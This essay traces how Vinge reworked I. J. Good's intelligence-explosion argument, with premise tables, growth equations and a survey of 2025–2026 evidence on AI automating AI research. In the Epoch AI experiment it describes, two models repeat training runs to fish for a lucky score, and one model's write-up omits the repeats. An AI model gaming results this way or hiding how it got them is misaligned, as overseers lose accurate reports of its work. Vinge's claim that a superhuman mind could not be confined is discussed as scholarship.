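# From "the last invention" to "the end of the human era": how Vernor Vinge changed I. J. Good's intelligence explosion argument

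## Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's 1993 paper

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines could design better machines than people can. The British statistician I. J. Good used the term in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine far cleverer than any person could design one cleverer still, so people would never need to invent anything else. Good wanted such a machine built soon, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on it. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and agreed that machine intelligence would increase rapidly in this way. He concluded that the human era would end shortly afterwards, and that human extinction was possible.

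### The two authors

Good (1916–2009) took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and in 1941 joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. According to his curriculum vitae, *Good IJ Vitae*, he was the main statistician there under Alan Turing, then under the chess champion Hugh Alexander and the mathematician Max Newman, and worked on the Enigma cipher and a German teleprinter cipher codenamed Tunny. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) notes that ideas from that period contributed to his later work on Bayesian inference. Bayesian statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. After the war Good lectured on mathematics and electronic computing at Manchester, then spent eleven years at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He also advised IBM for a few weeks in 1958–59, partly on the Perceptron, an early artificial neural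 network. From 1967 he was a professor at Virginia Tech.

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full time. He published his first story in 1965, the year of Good's paper. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* dates his reputation from *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet in an early version of cyberspace. Three of his later novels won the Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers who have skipped forward through time find that an evolving humanity left Earth behind long ago. *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), an obituary in the trade magazine Locus, puts the idea of the technological singularity ahead of all his fiction.

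### Good's paper

Good's paper was published in 1965, in the sixth volume of the series *Advances in Computers*, but he had written it earlier. A footnote on the first page explains that it grew out of two talks, one at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and the other at the January 1963 winter meetings of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. During those years he was a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body that works for the military.

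Very little of Good's paper is about the intelligence explosion. The paper runs from page 31 to page 88, and the argument takes up one paragraph in a section of about four pages, "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value".

Good spends most of the remaining pages on a theory of how the brain stores and recalls meaning. He starts from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a group of neurons that excite one another and so keep firing together for a while. Good adds the subassembly, a smaller group that can stay active below the level of awareness after the full assembly stops firing. In his theory, a statement's meaning for a particular hearer lies in the subassemblies it leaves active, because they make some later thoughts more likely and others less likely. Two statements mean nearly the same thing when they leave nearly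 the same subassemblies active.

He also gave the theory a mathematical form. Suppose a hearer has just had a sequence of thoughts T and is in a frame of mind G. To a first approximation the meaning of a statement s is then the collection of values, for every assembly A, every T and every G, of

log [ P(A | T, G, s) / P(A | T, G, not-s) ]

The upper probability is the chance that A fires next when the hearer has just learned that s is true, and the lower one is the same chance when the hearer has just learned that s is false. A large positive value means that the statement pushes the hearer's thoughts strongly towards A. Negating s reverses the sign of each value. Statisticians call a ratio of this kind a weight of evidence.

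Good thought the brain stores meanings and forgets wordings because this saves space. If every proposition had a hundred possible wordings, which he admits is a pure guess, storing only the meaning would cut the space needed for propositions by a factor of 100 and the space for links between pairs of propositions by a factor of 10,000.

Good wrote that to design an ultraintelligent machine, people would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He did not offer a detailed design, but he guessed that the first such machine would contain a vast artificial neural network that could use an ordinary computer. He also guessed that a very large number of the machine's parts would have to work at once, and that it would learn through reward and punishment, much as a child does.

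In the famous paragraph, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be able to produce others better than itself. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (the docility condition).

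The rest of those four pages is mostly about money and engineering. Good asks what the machine would be worth to the world and estimates the price of simulating a whole brain at ten dollars a neuron. He expects that, until the machine is built, the best intellectual work will come from people and computers working very closely together. In his conclusions, which he describes as mainly his own opinions, he says that, more probably than not, someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

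### Vinge's paper

Vinge wrote for an audience of space engineers. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the VISION-21 symposium, which met at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The organisers wanted a forum for speculative, long-range ideas. In the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), they say their subject was the exploration and development of space over the next thousand years. The other keynote speakers were the roboticist Hans Moravec, the planetary scientist Carol Stoker and Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality.

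Vinge had already sketched the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, in a piece that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry lists as the earliest known use of the term. The 1993 version reached a wider public that winter, when *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine for general readers, printed a slightly changed text. A revised text that circulates online, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), has no abstract, so it lacks the sentence announcing the end of the human era.

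He builds the paper around questions, and the first is what the Singularity is. Vinge uses the word for the creation, by technology, of intelligence greater than human. He lists four ways in which it might come about:

- people build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- the links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
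- biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Steady progress in computer hardware persuaded Vinge that one of several routes to superhuman intelligence would succeed within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving in a regular way, for example by shooting off to infinity. Vinge used the word for a point in history at which he thought existing models of the future would fail. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he similarly said that things beyond it are completely unknowable. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary technical progress,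 only faster. For Vinge, the superhuman mind was the essence of the singularity, and he called the time after its arrival the post-human era.

Vinge's second question is whether the Singularity can be avoided. He considers the possibility that it cannot happen at all, and mentions the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who both argued against thinking machines. He adds a conjecture that a single neuron does far more computing than most people assume, in which case the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If any of these critics were right, he writes, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever wake up. He rejects the other possibility, that people could have the Singularity and choose not to, and goes on to argue that nobody could safely confine a superhuman mind or bind it with built-in rules.

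Vinge divides "greater than human" minds into two kinds. Weak superhumanity is a mind of human type that runs much faster, while strong superhumanity is a mind better in kind, though he admits that he can hardly say what it would be like. He doubts that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would arrive at one human insight.

Vinge concludes that the event is coming, then asks how bad the post-human era could be ("pretty bad") and whether people can still influence how it begins. This leads him to intelligence amplification, his name for reaching superhuman intelligence by enhancing people or joining them to computers and networks. He thinks this is probably easier than using artificial intelligence alone, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He suggests projects ranging from letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments to treating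 the whole internet as a combined human and machine tool. Good had also foreseen close partnerships between people and computers, but as a stopgap until the machine was ready. Vinge had hoped that his suggested projects would be clearly safer than artificial intelligence, but he reports that they were not, and that some looked frightening in their own right.

In the last part of his paper, Vinge imagined a future as good as anyone could wish, in which people become their own successors and live for as long as the universe allows. Even then, he thought, minds that can copy, merge and resize parts of themselves would be too strange to fit existing ideas of the self, or of good and evil.

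### The premises side by side

Neither author numbered his premises. The table does so, and it adds short names for the steps that have none in the originals.

| No. | Premise | Good | Vinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Feasibility.** People can create an intelligence greater than any human one. | Holds it, for a machine; more likely than not within the twentieth century | Holds it, by any of four routes; probably between 2005 and 2030, though it may prove impossible |
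| 2 | **Design as an intellectual activity.** Whatever surpasses people intellectually can also surpass them at designing machines. | States it outright | Quotes it from Good |
| 3 | **Self-improvement loop.** Each machine designs a more capable successor, which does the same. | Holds it; the result is "unquestionably" an explosion | Holds it; each round takes less time than the one before |
| 4 | **Rescue premise.** Human survival depends on building the machine early. | Opening sentence of the paper | Absent |
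| 5 | **Docility condition.** The machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. | Proviso to the claim about the last invention | Quotes it, then argues that neither confinement nor built-in rules would work |
| 6 | **No tool.** Such a machine would not serve human purposes. | Not asserted, though he grants that the human race might become redundant | Holds it; people are not the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees either |
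| 7 | **Competition premise.** If the Singularity is possible, rivalry makes it unstoppable. | Absent | Holds it; any state, firm or group that abstains only lets someone else get there first |
| 8 | **Failure of prediction.** Existing models of the future stop working once the event occurs. | No part of the argument, though he expects society to change in an "unimaginable" way | Holds it; this is his reason for the word "Singularity" |

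Premises 1 to 3 imply an explosion, but not whether people would gain or lose by it. Good uses the docility condition to argue that they would gain. If the machine will explain how to control it, people can safely leave all further inventing to it. The rescue premise is his reason for hurry, and he states it at the start of his introduction, two pages before he defines the machine.

Vinge disagrees with Good about whether the machine would be docile. Directly after quoting Good, he credits him with capturing the essence of the runaway, but objects that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". The first consequence Vinge names is that the machine would not be anyone's tool. Nor does he think people could simply choose not to build it, because he assumes that competition would drive someone to do so. Because Vinge believes that life after the Singularity can't be predicted,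 he describes it almost entirely through analogies, above all with the rise of humans among the animals.

Even where their arguments overlap, Good and Vinge start from slightly different assumptions. Good defines his machine as one that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. Vinge assumes only a greater-than-human intelligence and says less about which activities it excels at. He argues that such an intelligence would speed up progress in general, and he sees no reason why that progress would not include the creation of still greater intelligences.

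## The self-improvement loop, which Vinge kept

### Good's version

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies only the first round of the loop, in which the machine designs a better machine than people could. For an explosion, the new machine must also be better at design, by enough to matter, and the same must hold for many more rounds. Good gives no argument for this beyond the word "unquestionably", though he mentions in his introduction that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, using principles he does not try to guess.

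One of the two objections Good did answer came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. In that version of the loop, a single machine keeps upgrading itself instead of designing successors.

The other objection came from B. V. Bowden, an early promoter of computers in Britain. He said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good took this as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He accepted that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build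 an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

The argument depends heavily on that reply to get from a machine that equals people to one that far surpasses them. "Fairly probable" is also much weaker than "unquestionably". Good does not explain why the price should double rather than rise a hundredfold. Presumably he means that twice the money buys twice the artificial neurons, but a few paragraphs later he cites an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one. He suggests, apparently as a joke, that some whales may be ultraintelligent.

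### Vinge's version

Like Good, Vinge moves from human-level to superhuman machines with little argument. He writes that if people can create a machine as intelligent as a human, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He adds that each new generation of minds would arrive on a "still-shorter time scale" than the one before.

Vinge argues by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a new design by letting the animal live or die. In Vinge's phrase, the world acts as its own simulator. Humans can simulate the results of different actions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought a computer that ran such simulations much faster would leave people as far behind as people have left the lower animals.

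This gives Vinge a mechanism that Good lacks, although it supports a single large jump better than an endless series of them. The gain comes from replacing tests in the world with faster simulations. Once a fast computer runs those simulations, it is less clear where another gain of that size would come from. Some tests also can't be replaced this way. Somebody has to manufacture a new chip to find out whether it works, and the usual way to learn whether a new training method helps is to train a model with it.

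Vinge expected the runaway to be very quick. He asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman mind appears, and mentioned a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. The runaway might surprise even the researchers who triggered it, because they would think they were only adjusting a few parameters.

Vinge offered a levelling-off in hardware performance as a sign that the Singularity would not happen. He thought the cause would be people's inability to automate the increasingly complex design work needed to sustain progress. So for Vinge, as for Good, the self-improvement loop depends on whether machines can take over the design of machines.

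### A worked example

Suppose the first redesign takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 / (1 − ½) = 48 months.

In theory, an unlimited number of redesigns fits into four years. Suppose instead that each redesign takes 10% longer than the last because the easy improvements have gone. The second then takes 26.4 months, the tenth nearly 57, and the first ten together almost 32 years. The machines keep improving, but there is no intelligence explosion.

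The size of each improvement matters as much as the timetable. If every redesign doubles the machine's ability, ten redesigns multiply that ability by 1,024. If the first adds 50%, the next 25%, the next 12.5% and so on, even an unlimited number of redesigns leaves the machine at about 2.4 times its original ability. On the faster timetable, it would reach that ceiling within 48 months.

A single equation can hold both the timing and the size of the gains:

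dI/dt = cI^r

Here, I is the machine's intelligence on some numerical scale, and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. The constant c stands for everything that affects growth but does not depend on the machine's intelligence, such as a fixed budget or supply of chips. The exponent r measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. When r is 0, a more intelligent machine improves no faster than a less intelligent one.

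The doubling time of I is proportional to I^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If every redesign doubles the machine's intelligence, this rule gives the values of r that correspond to the worked example.

| Value of r | Time per doubling | Growth starting from I₀ | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Lengthens | I = [I₀^(1−r) + (1−r)ct]^(1/(1−r)), which keeps rising but never explodes | Each redesign takes 10% longer: r ≈ 0.86 |
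| Exactly 1 | Constant | I = I₀e^(ct), ordinary exponential growth | Every redesign takes 24 months |
| Above 1 | Shrinks | I becomes infinite at t = I₀^(1−r) / ((r−1)c) | Each redesign takes half as long: r = 2, infinite at 48 months |

Vinge calls the event an "exponential runaway", which, read literally, means r = 1. Exponential growth can be very fast, but its doubling time is constant, as with money at compound interest, and it never becomes infinite at a finite date. A mathematical singularity requires r above 1, and so do Vinge's ever shorter generations if each brings at least the same proportional gain as the last. He was probably using "exponential" loosely. His choice of the word "Singularity" does not depend on the value of r, because he used it to mean that existing models of the future would fail.

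Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a value above 1 can hold only until limits on energy, materials or the speed of signals bring it down. The dispute is about how far intelligence would increase before then.

The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, so the same series of machines can have r = 1 on one scale and r = 0 on another. Good's definition does not set a scale, because it only ranks the machine above every person and gives no unit. Anyone who proposes a value for r therefore has to say what I measures. It might be a test score or the amount of research a machine can do in a year, and r can differ between the two.

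### How questionable is "unquestionably"?

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument and made its assumptions explicit. He uses AI+ for a machine more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for one that surpasses the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person surpasses a mouse. His argument that AI+ leads to AI++ relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on up to AI++. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Chalmers makes it conditional by adding the proviso "absent defeaters" to his premises. Defeaters could include a war, a shortage of resources, or machines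 with no wish to continue the sequence.

Proportional gains do not guarantee speed either. At 10% a generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, or 98 years if each generation takes two years. Few people would call that an explosion. The generations also have to get shorter, as Vinge asserted they would.

Chalmers considers the possibility that returns diminish, so that a 10% improvement in the designer yields only a 5% improvement in the next design, but he thinks the opposite is more likely. He points out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped invent the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. This example offers limited support because it compares two people facing the same problems at the same date, whereas each designer in the loop must make progress after its predecessors have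 found the easier ideas.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took up that problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which treats the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the central issue. These returns are the additional thinking power a machine gets when it uses its existing thinking power to improve itself. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky saw no sign that each further gain in hominid intelligence had required ever stronger natural selection. That suggests returns do not collapse just above the ape level. He also considered computer chess, which supports his view less because exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady gains in playing strength.

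Yudkowsky, one of the best-known defenders of Good's idea, was much less certain than Good, who had written that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. Yudkowsky thought the evidence as a whole favoured one, but he did not claim to have settled the matter. He proposed that each side write down the return curves it believed in and say which of them history had ruled out.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the growth assumptions are implausible, partly because good ideas become harder to find. He cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the regular doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If self-improving machines met the same trend, each round of improvement would take more effort than the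 one before.

That figure is less damaging to Good's argument than it first appears. An eighteenfold increase is slightly more than four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. Let R be all the research done so far, and suppose that each doubling of R produces λ doublings of output. Output is then proportional to R^λ. If the output does the research, R grows at a rate proportional to R^λ, which is the equation from the worked example with λ in place of r. The threshold is again 1, and λ can be well above it even when returns diminish steeply for each researcher.

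The calculation shows that "ideas are getting harder to find" is compatible with either answer, depending on how much harder they get. It does not show that chip improvement was ever close to becoming explosive. People designed the chips, those people did not think faster as the chips improved, and each generation needed a more expensive factory.

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. A process with several essential stages can go no faster than its slowest stage allows. Take the worked example again, with redesigns that halve in length and double the machine's ability, but suppose that a tenth of the original 24 months is work that cannot be sped up, perhaps because it depends on a factory or a long training run. No redesign can then take less than 2.4 months, so the total time no longer converges on 48 months, and growth settles down to an ordinary exponential. But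 the first ten redesigns, which bring the thousandfold increase, still take only 67 months instead of 48. A bottleneck of that size would remove the mathematical singularity but leave most of what worried Vinge. To support the sceptic's conclusion, the slow part would have to be much larger, or would have to grow as the research became more difficult.

Thorstad also points out that the performance of computer systems, such as chess programs, tends to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind them. This comparison again depends on the scale used to measure performance, and neither side has a scale that the other must accept. Equal steps in a chess rating need not be equally valuable, and a small gain in a machine's score may be a large gain in the research it can do.

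### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Good and Vinge could only guess at the returns to research by machines. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate them in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered a case where AI systems do all AI research and the supply of chips stays fixed, so only better software can drive the loop. They used the test just described, which is whether software doubles more than once for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

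Software has improved quickly. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Eth and Davidson compare this kind of progress with the growth of research effort and think the evidence favours a value above 1, with a great deal of uncertainty. The main weakness of their estimate is that researchers' computing power for experiments was also growing rapidly during this period. If the experiments drove the progress, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would do worse than the estimate implies. Eth and Davidson reply that better researchers would choose better experiments and learn more from small ones.

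By 2026 there was direct evidence from inside a company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and where computing power goes. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the first of these. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Its model Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement).

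Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and staff, and Claude did none of the work entirely alone. The rise is very steep for six months, even allowing for Claude having graded its own work. But the share of tasks a machine leads doesn't measure the speed of progress. A company could automate a quarter of its work and gain little if the remaining work limited its speed.

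The best evidence on the speed itself is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing use, staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

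According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors.

The pace of progress can double without the self-improvement loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning. A new approach to training can evidently produce a jump of this size. The argument therefore depends as much on METR's attribution of the speedup to AI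 assistance as on its estimate of the speed, and the attribution is the more tentative of the two.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. But one doubling of the pace is not enough to determine the value of r. At this stage, a single gain from new tools would look much like the start of a compounding series. The extrapolation assumes that the gains will compound, as Good did.

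Results against the companies' own thresholds are also mixed. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra reads the METR report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already passed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached, as FutureSearch notes.

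The strongest evidence against a closed loop comes from an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models had to discover a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI chose a recent human-invented method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

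On a generous assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye reduced the figure to 15% after allowing for repeated runs, which had raised its score, and for its technique, which made training much slower. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, which Fable 5 described in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats. Two newer models probably knew the human method from their training data but still did not match its results, so the models had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as having them.

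This is only one task, with one human method for comparison, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Still, it tests the ability that the loop requires. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives similar evidence from two case studies. In each, agents tackled the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but could not yet do the open-ended part of the research.

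Engineering and invention seem to be advancing at different speeds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model development into engineering and research, and reports that AI systems went from about 20% success on a benchmark for reproducing results in 2024 to near-perfect scores fifteen months later. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes deep improvements from shallow ones. Its example of a deep one is Muon, a method people devised in October 2024 during a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An AI system later beat the best human versions of a piece of graphics-chip code by more than 15%, and the experts who had set the task judged its strategy similar to the best human ones but better executed. Such skill in execution speeds up research and may account for much of what METR measured.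 But if deep ideas stay scarce, the gains will shrink as the shallow ones run out.

Whether r is above 1 remains unknown, and it may also be getting harder to find out. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from their tests of public models that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow. On the evidence so far, machines are doing a large and rising share of the work that makes better machines, which is more than most of Good's critics would have allowed.

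### The two forecasts

Good's reasons for expecting a certain kind of machine do not imply his date for it, the end of the twentieth century. He estimated that the human cortex had about five billion neurons, all able to work at once, and expected computers to perform each operation perhaps a million times faster. From this comparison, he guessed that the machine's parts would have to work in parallel, and he suggested tiny radio transmitters as one way to connect them. He hoped that by about 1980 people working closely with computers would achieve enough to attract large grants.

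He was also sure that large computers would by then run at a billion pulses per second. Ordinary commercial processors reached that speed only in 2000, the last year of his forecast, and no ultraintelligent machine existed by then. His guess about the design was much more accurate than his date. Today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks that run on highly parallel chips and learn partly by reinforcement, although they don't use the radio links between neurons that he suggested.

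Vinge based his forecast of 2005 to 2030 mainly on the rate of hardware progress, whereas Good did not base his on any rate. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range is almost the same. He expected many false starts with the software, so he thought self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

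A hardware trend can show when enough computing power will be available, but not when somebody will know what to do with it, and Vinge did not quantify his allowance for false starts. He did say that hardware curves flattening in the early 2000s would be a sign of failure. Processor clock speeds stalled in the middle of that decade, but manufacturers kept raising total performance by running more processors side by side, much as Good had expected of his machine.

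In December 2026, Vinge's period has four years left. His test is easier to pass than Good's, because he requires greater-than-human intelligence, while Good requires superiority in every intellectual activity. In the Epoch AI experiment, the models of mid-2026 were well short of people at inventing a training method, so they did not meet Good's definition. Vinge did not specify which abilities a machine would need, so people may well disagree in 2030 about whether he was right.

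### What the loop leaves open

Good and Vinge drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same loop, and the loop alone doesn't show which of them is right. The equation gives the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows, but it has no term for what the machine does with that intelligence or for whose benefit. Good partly admits this when he tries to put a price on his machine, writing that it would be worth far more than any person, "although the sign is uncertain". His good outcome depends on the docility condition, while Vinge reaches his bad one by denying that such a machine would be anyone's tool.

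The value of r does affect how long people would have to notice and correct a mistake. The second to the tenth redesigns fit into two years if each takes half as long as the last, but are spread over thirty if each takes 10% longer. The extra time protects people only if the machine, or whoever directs it, would otherwise do harm, and a fast loop would bring help as quickly as harm. A slow loop doesn't guarantee safety either, because one machine that far surpassed every person could save or ruin a great many lives without ever designing another.

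## Good's claim that survival depends on the machine, which Vinge dropped

Good expected his machine to save the human race. He opens his paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", then turns immediately to the brain. He never names the danger, estimates how likely people are to perish without the machine, or explains why nothing less would save them. In his conclusions, he repeats that the machine will be the last invention people need to make, but he does not mention survival.

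Good ends the opening paragraph by saying that man will probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image". In ancient drama, the deus ex machina was a god lowered onto the stage by a crane to save the characters when nothing else could. Good may only have wanted the pun on "machine", but the suggestion of rescue fits his first sentence.

### What the machine would be worth

Good comes closest to giving a reason when he estimates the machine's value. He starts from a published claim that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggests valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubts that anyone would spend more than a millikeynes, a billionth of that value, to build it.

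Good's units are a joke, but he has a serious reason for them, which is that the machine would give people a good chance of surviving indefinitely. This is a weaker claim than his opening sentence, that survival depends on the machine. The opening sentence implies that people are doomed without the machine, while the later reason allows that they might have a fair chance anyway.

Good admits in the same passage that the sign is uncertain. If a megakeynes of benefit and a megakeynes of harm are equally likely, the machine is worth nothing on average.

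Good had already written in 1959 that an intelligence explosion could lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, in a version of the argument quoted by the blogger lukeprog in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He thought some outcomes were worse than extinction. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog also quotes, he imagines that people have died out and left behind machines without consciousness. He gives this "zombie world" a utility of zero, and gives a negative utility to societies where most people live in misery while a few live in luxury.

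### Which danger did Good mean?

The paper contains one clue to why Good thought survival depended on the machine. He writes that the machines will create social problems but might also solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". "Microbes" must mean disease, but the problems created by men could be anything from poverty to nuclear war.

Good may have had nuclear war in mind, but the dates don't settle it. He gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. His footnote gives only the month of the conference, so he may have spoken before President Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles on 22 October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them on the 28th. By the time Good revised the paper in May 1964, the two superpowers had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The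 printed text doesn't show whether he used his opening sentence in either talk.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat looked to Good's life to explain why he thought survival depended on the machine. Good's father had escaped the pogroms in Poland, and Good, who was Jewish, had worked against the Nazis with some of the earliest electronic computers. Golde Holtzman, a friend and fellow statistician, told Barrat that the war, the Holocaust and Turing's fate were the three things that stirred Good's feelings. Barrat inferred that a man who had seen machines help save the world in the 1940s might expect a cleverer machine to do so again. He also wrote that Good felt humanity was beset by problems such as the arms race, pollution and war, but Barrat chose those examples himself.

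Barrat concedes that there is no direct link between the codebreaking machines and the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), an interview with his former pupil David Banks, Good said he had been moved to write the paper after studying artificial neural networks. This fits the paper's contents, which are mostly about neurons. Good could hardly have mentioned the wartime machines in 1965, because the codebreakers had sworn to keep them secret for thirty years. His silence is therefore not evidence against Barrat's reading, but nothing in the paper supports it either.

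Good did later link computers with preventing war. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he mentions a proposal for "press-button peace", evidently a play on the push-button war that people then feared. The proposal relied on computerised cooperation between countries, which may not need an ultraintelligent machine. This is the best evidence in Good's own words for the Cold War reading, but he wrote it five years after the sentence it is supposed to explain.

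Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on the machine, but he gives no argument for it, so readers have supplied their own. *Good 1964*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, treats the claim as early "mommy-tech", meaning machines that men invent to replace their mothers. The technology writer Nicholas Carr has a likelier explanation. In *The last invention*, a 2012 post on his blog Rough Type, he says Good was writing "in the shadow of the bomb".

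Carr was mainly interested in how the mood had changed since then. He was responding to news that Cambridge University was setting up a centre to study threats to human existence, including intelligent machines. In his account, Good feared the present and trusted the machine, which gave him hope. Carr thought people in 2012 feared the present less, but had lost faith in computers and come to dread the machine. He suspected that this change was better evidence about people than about the future.

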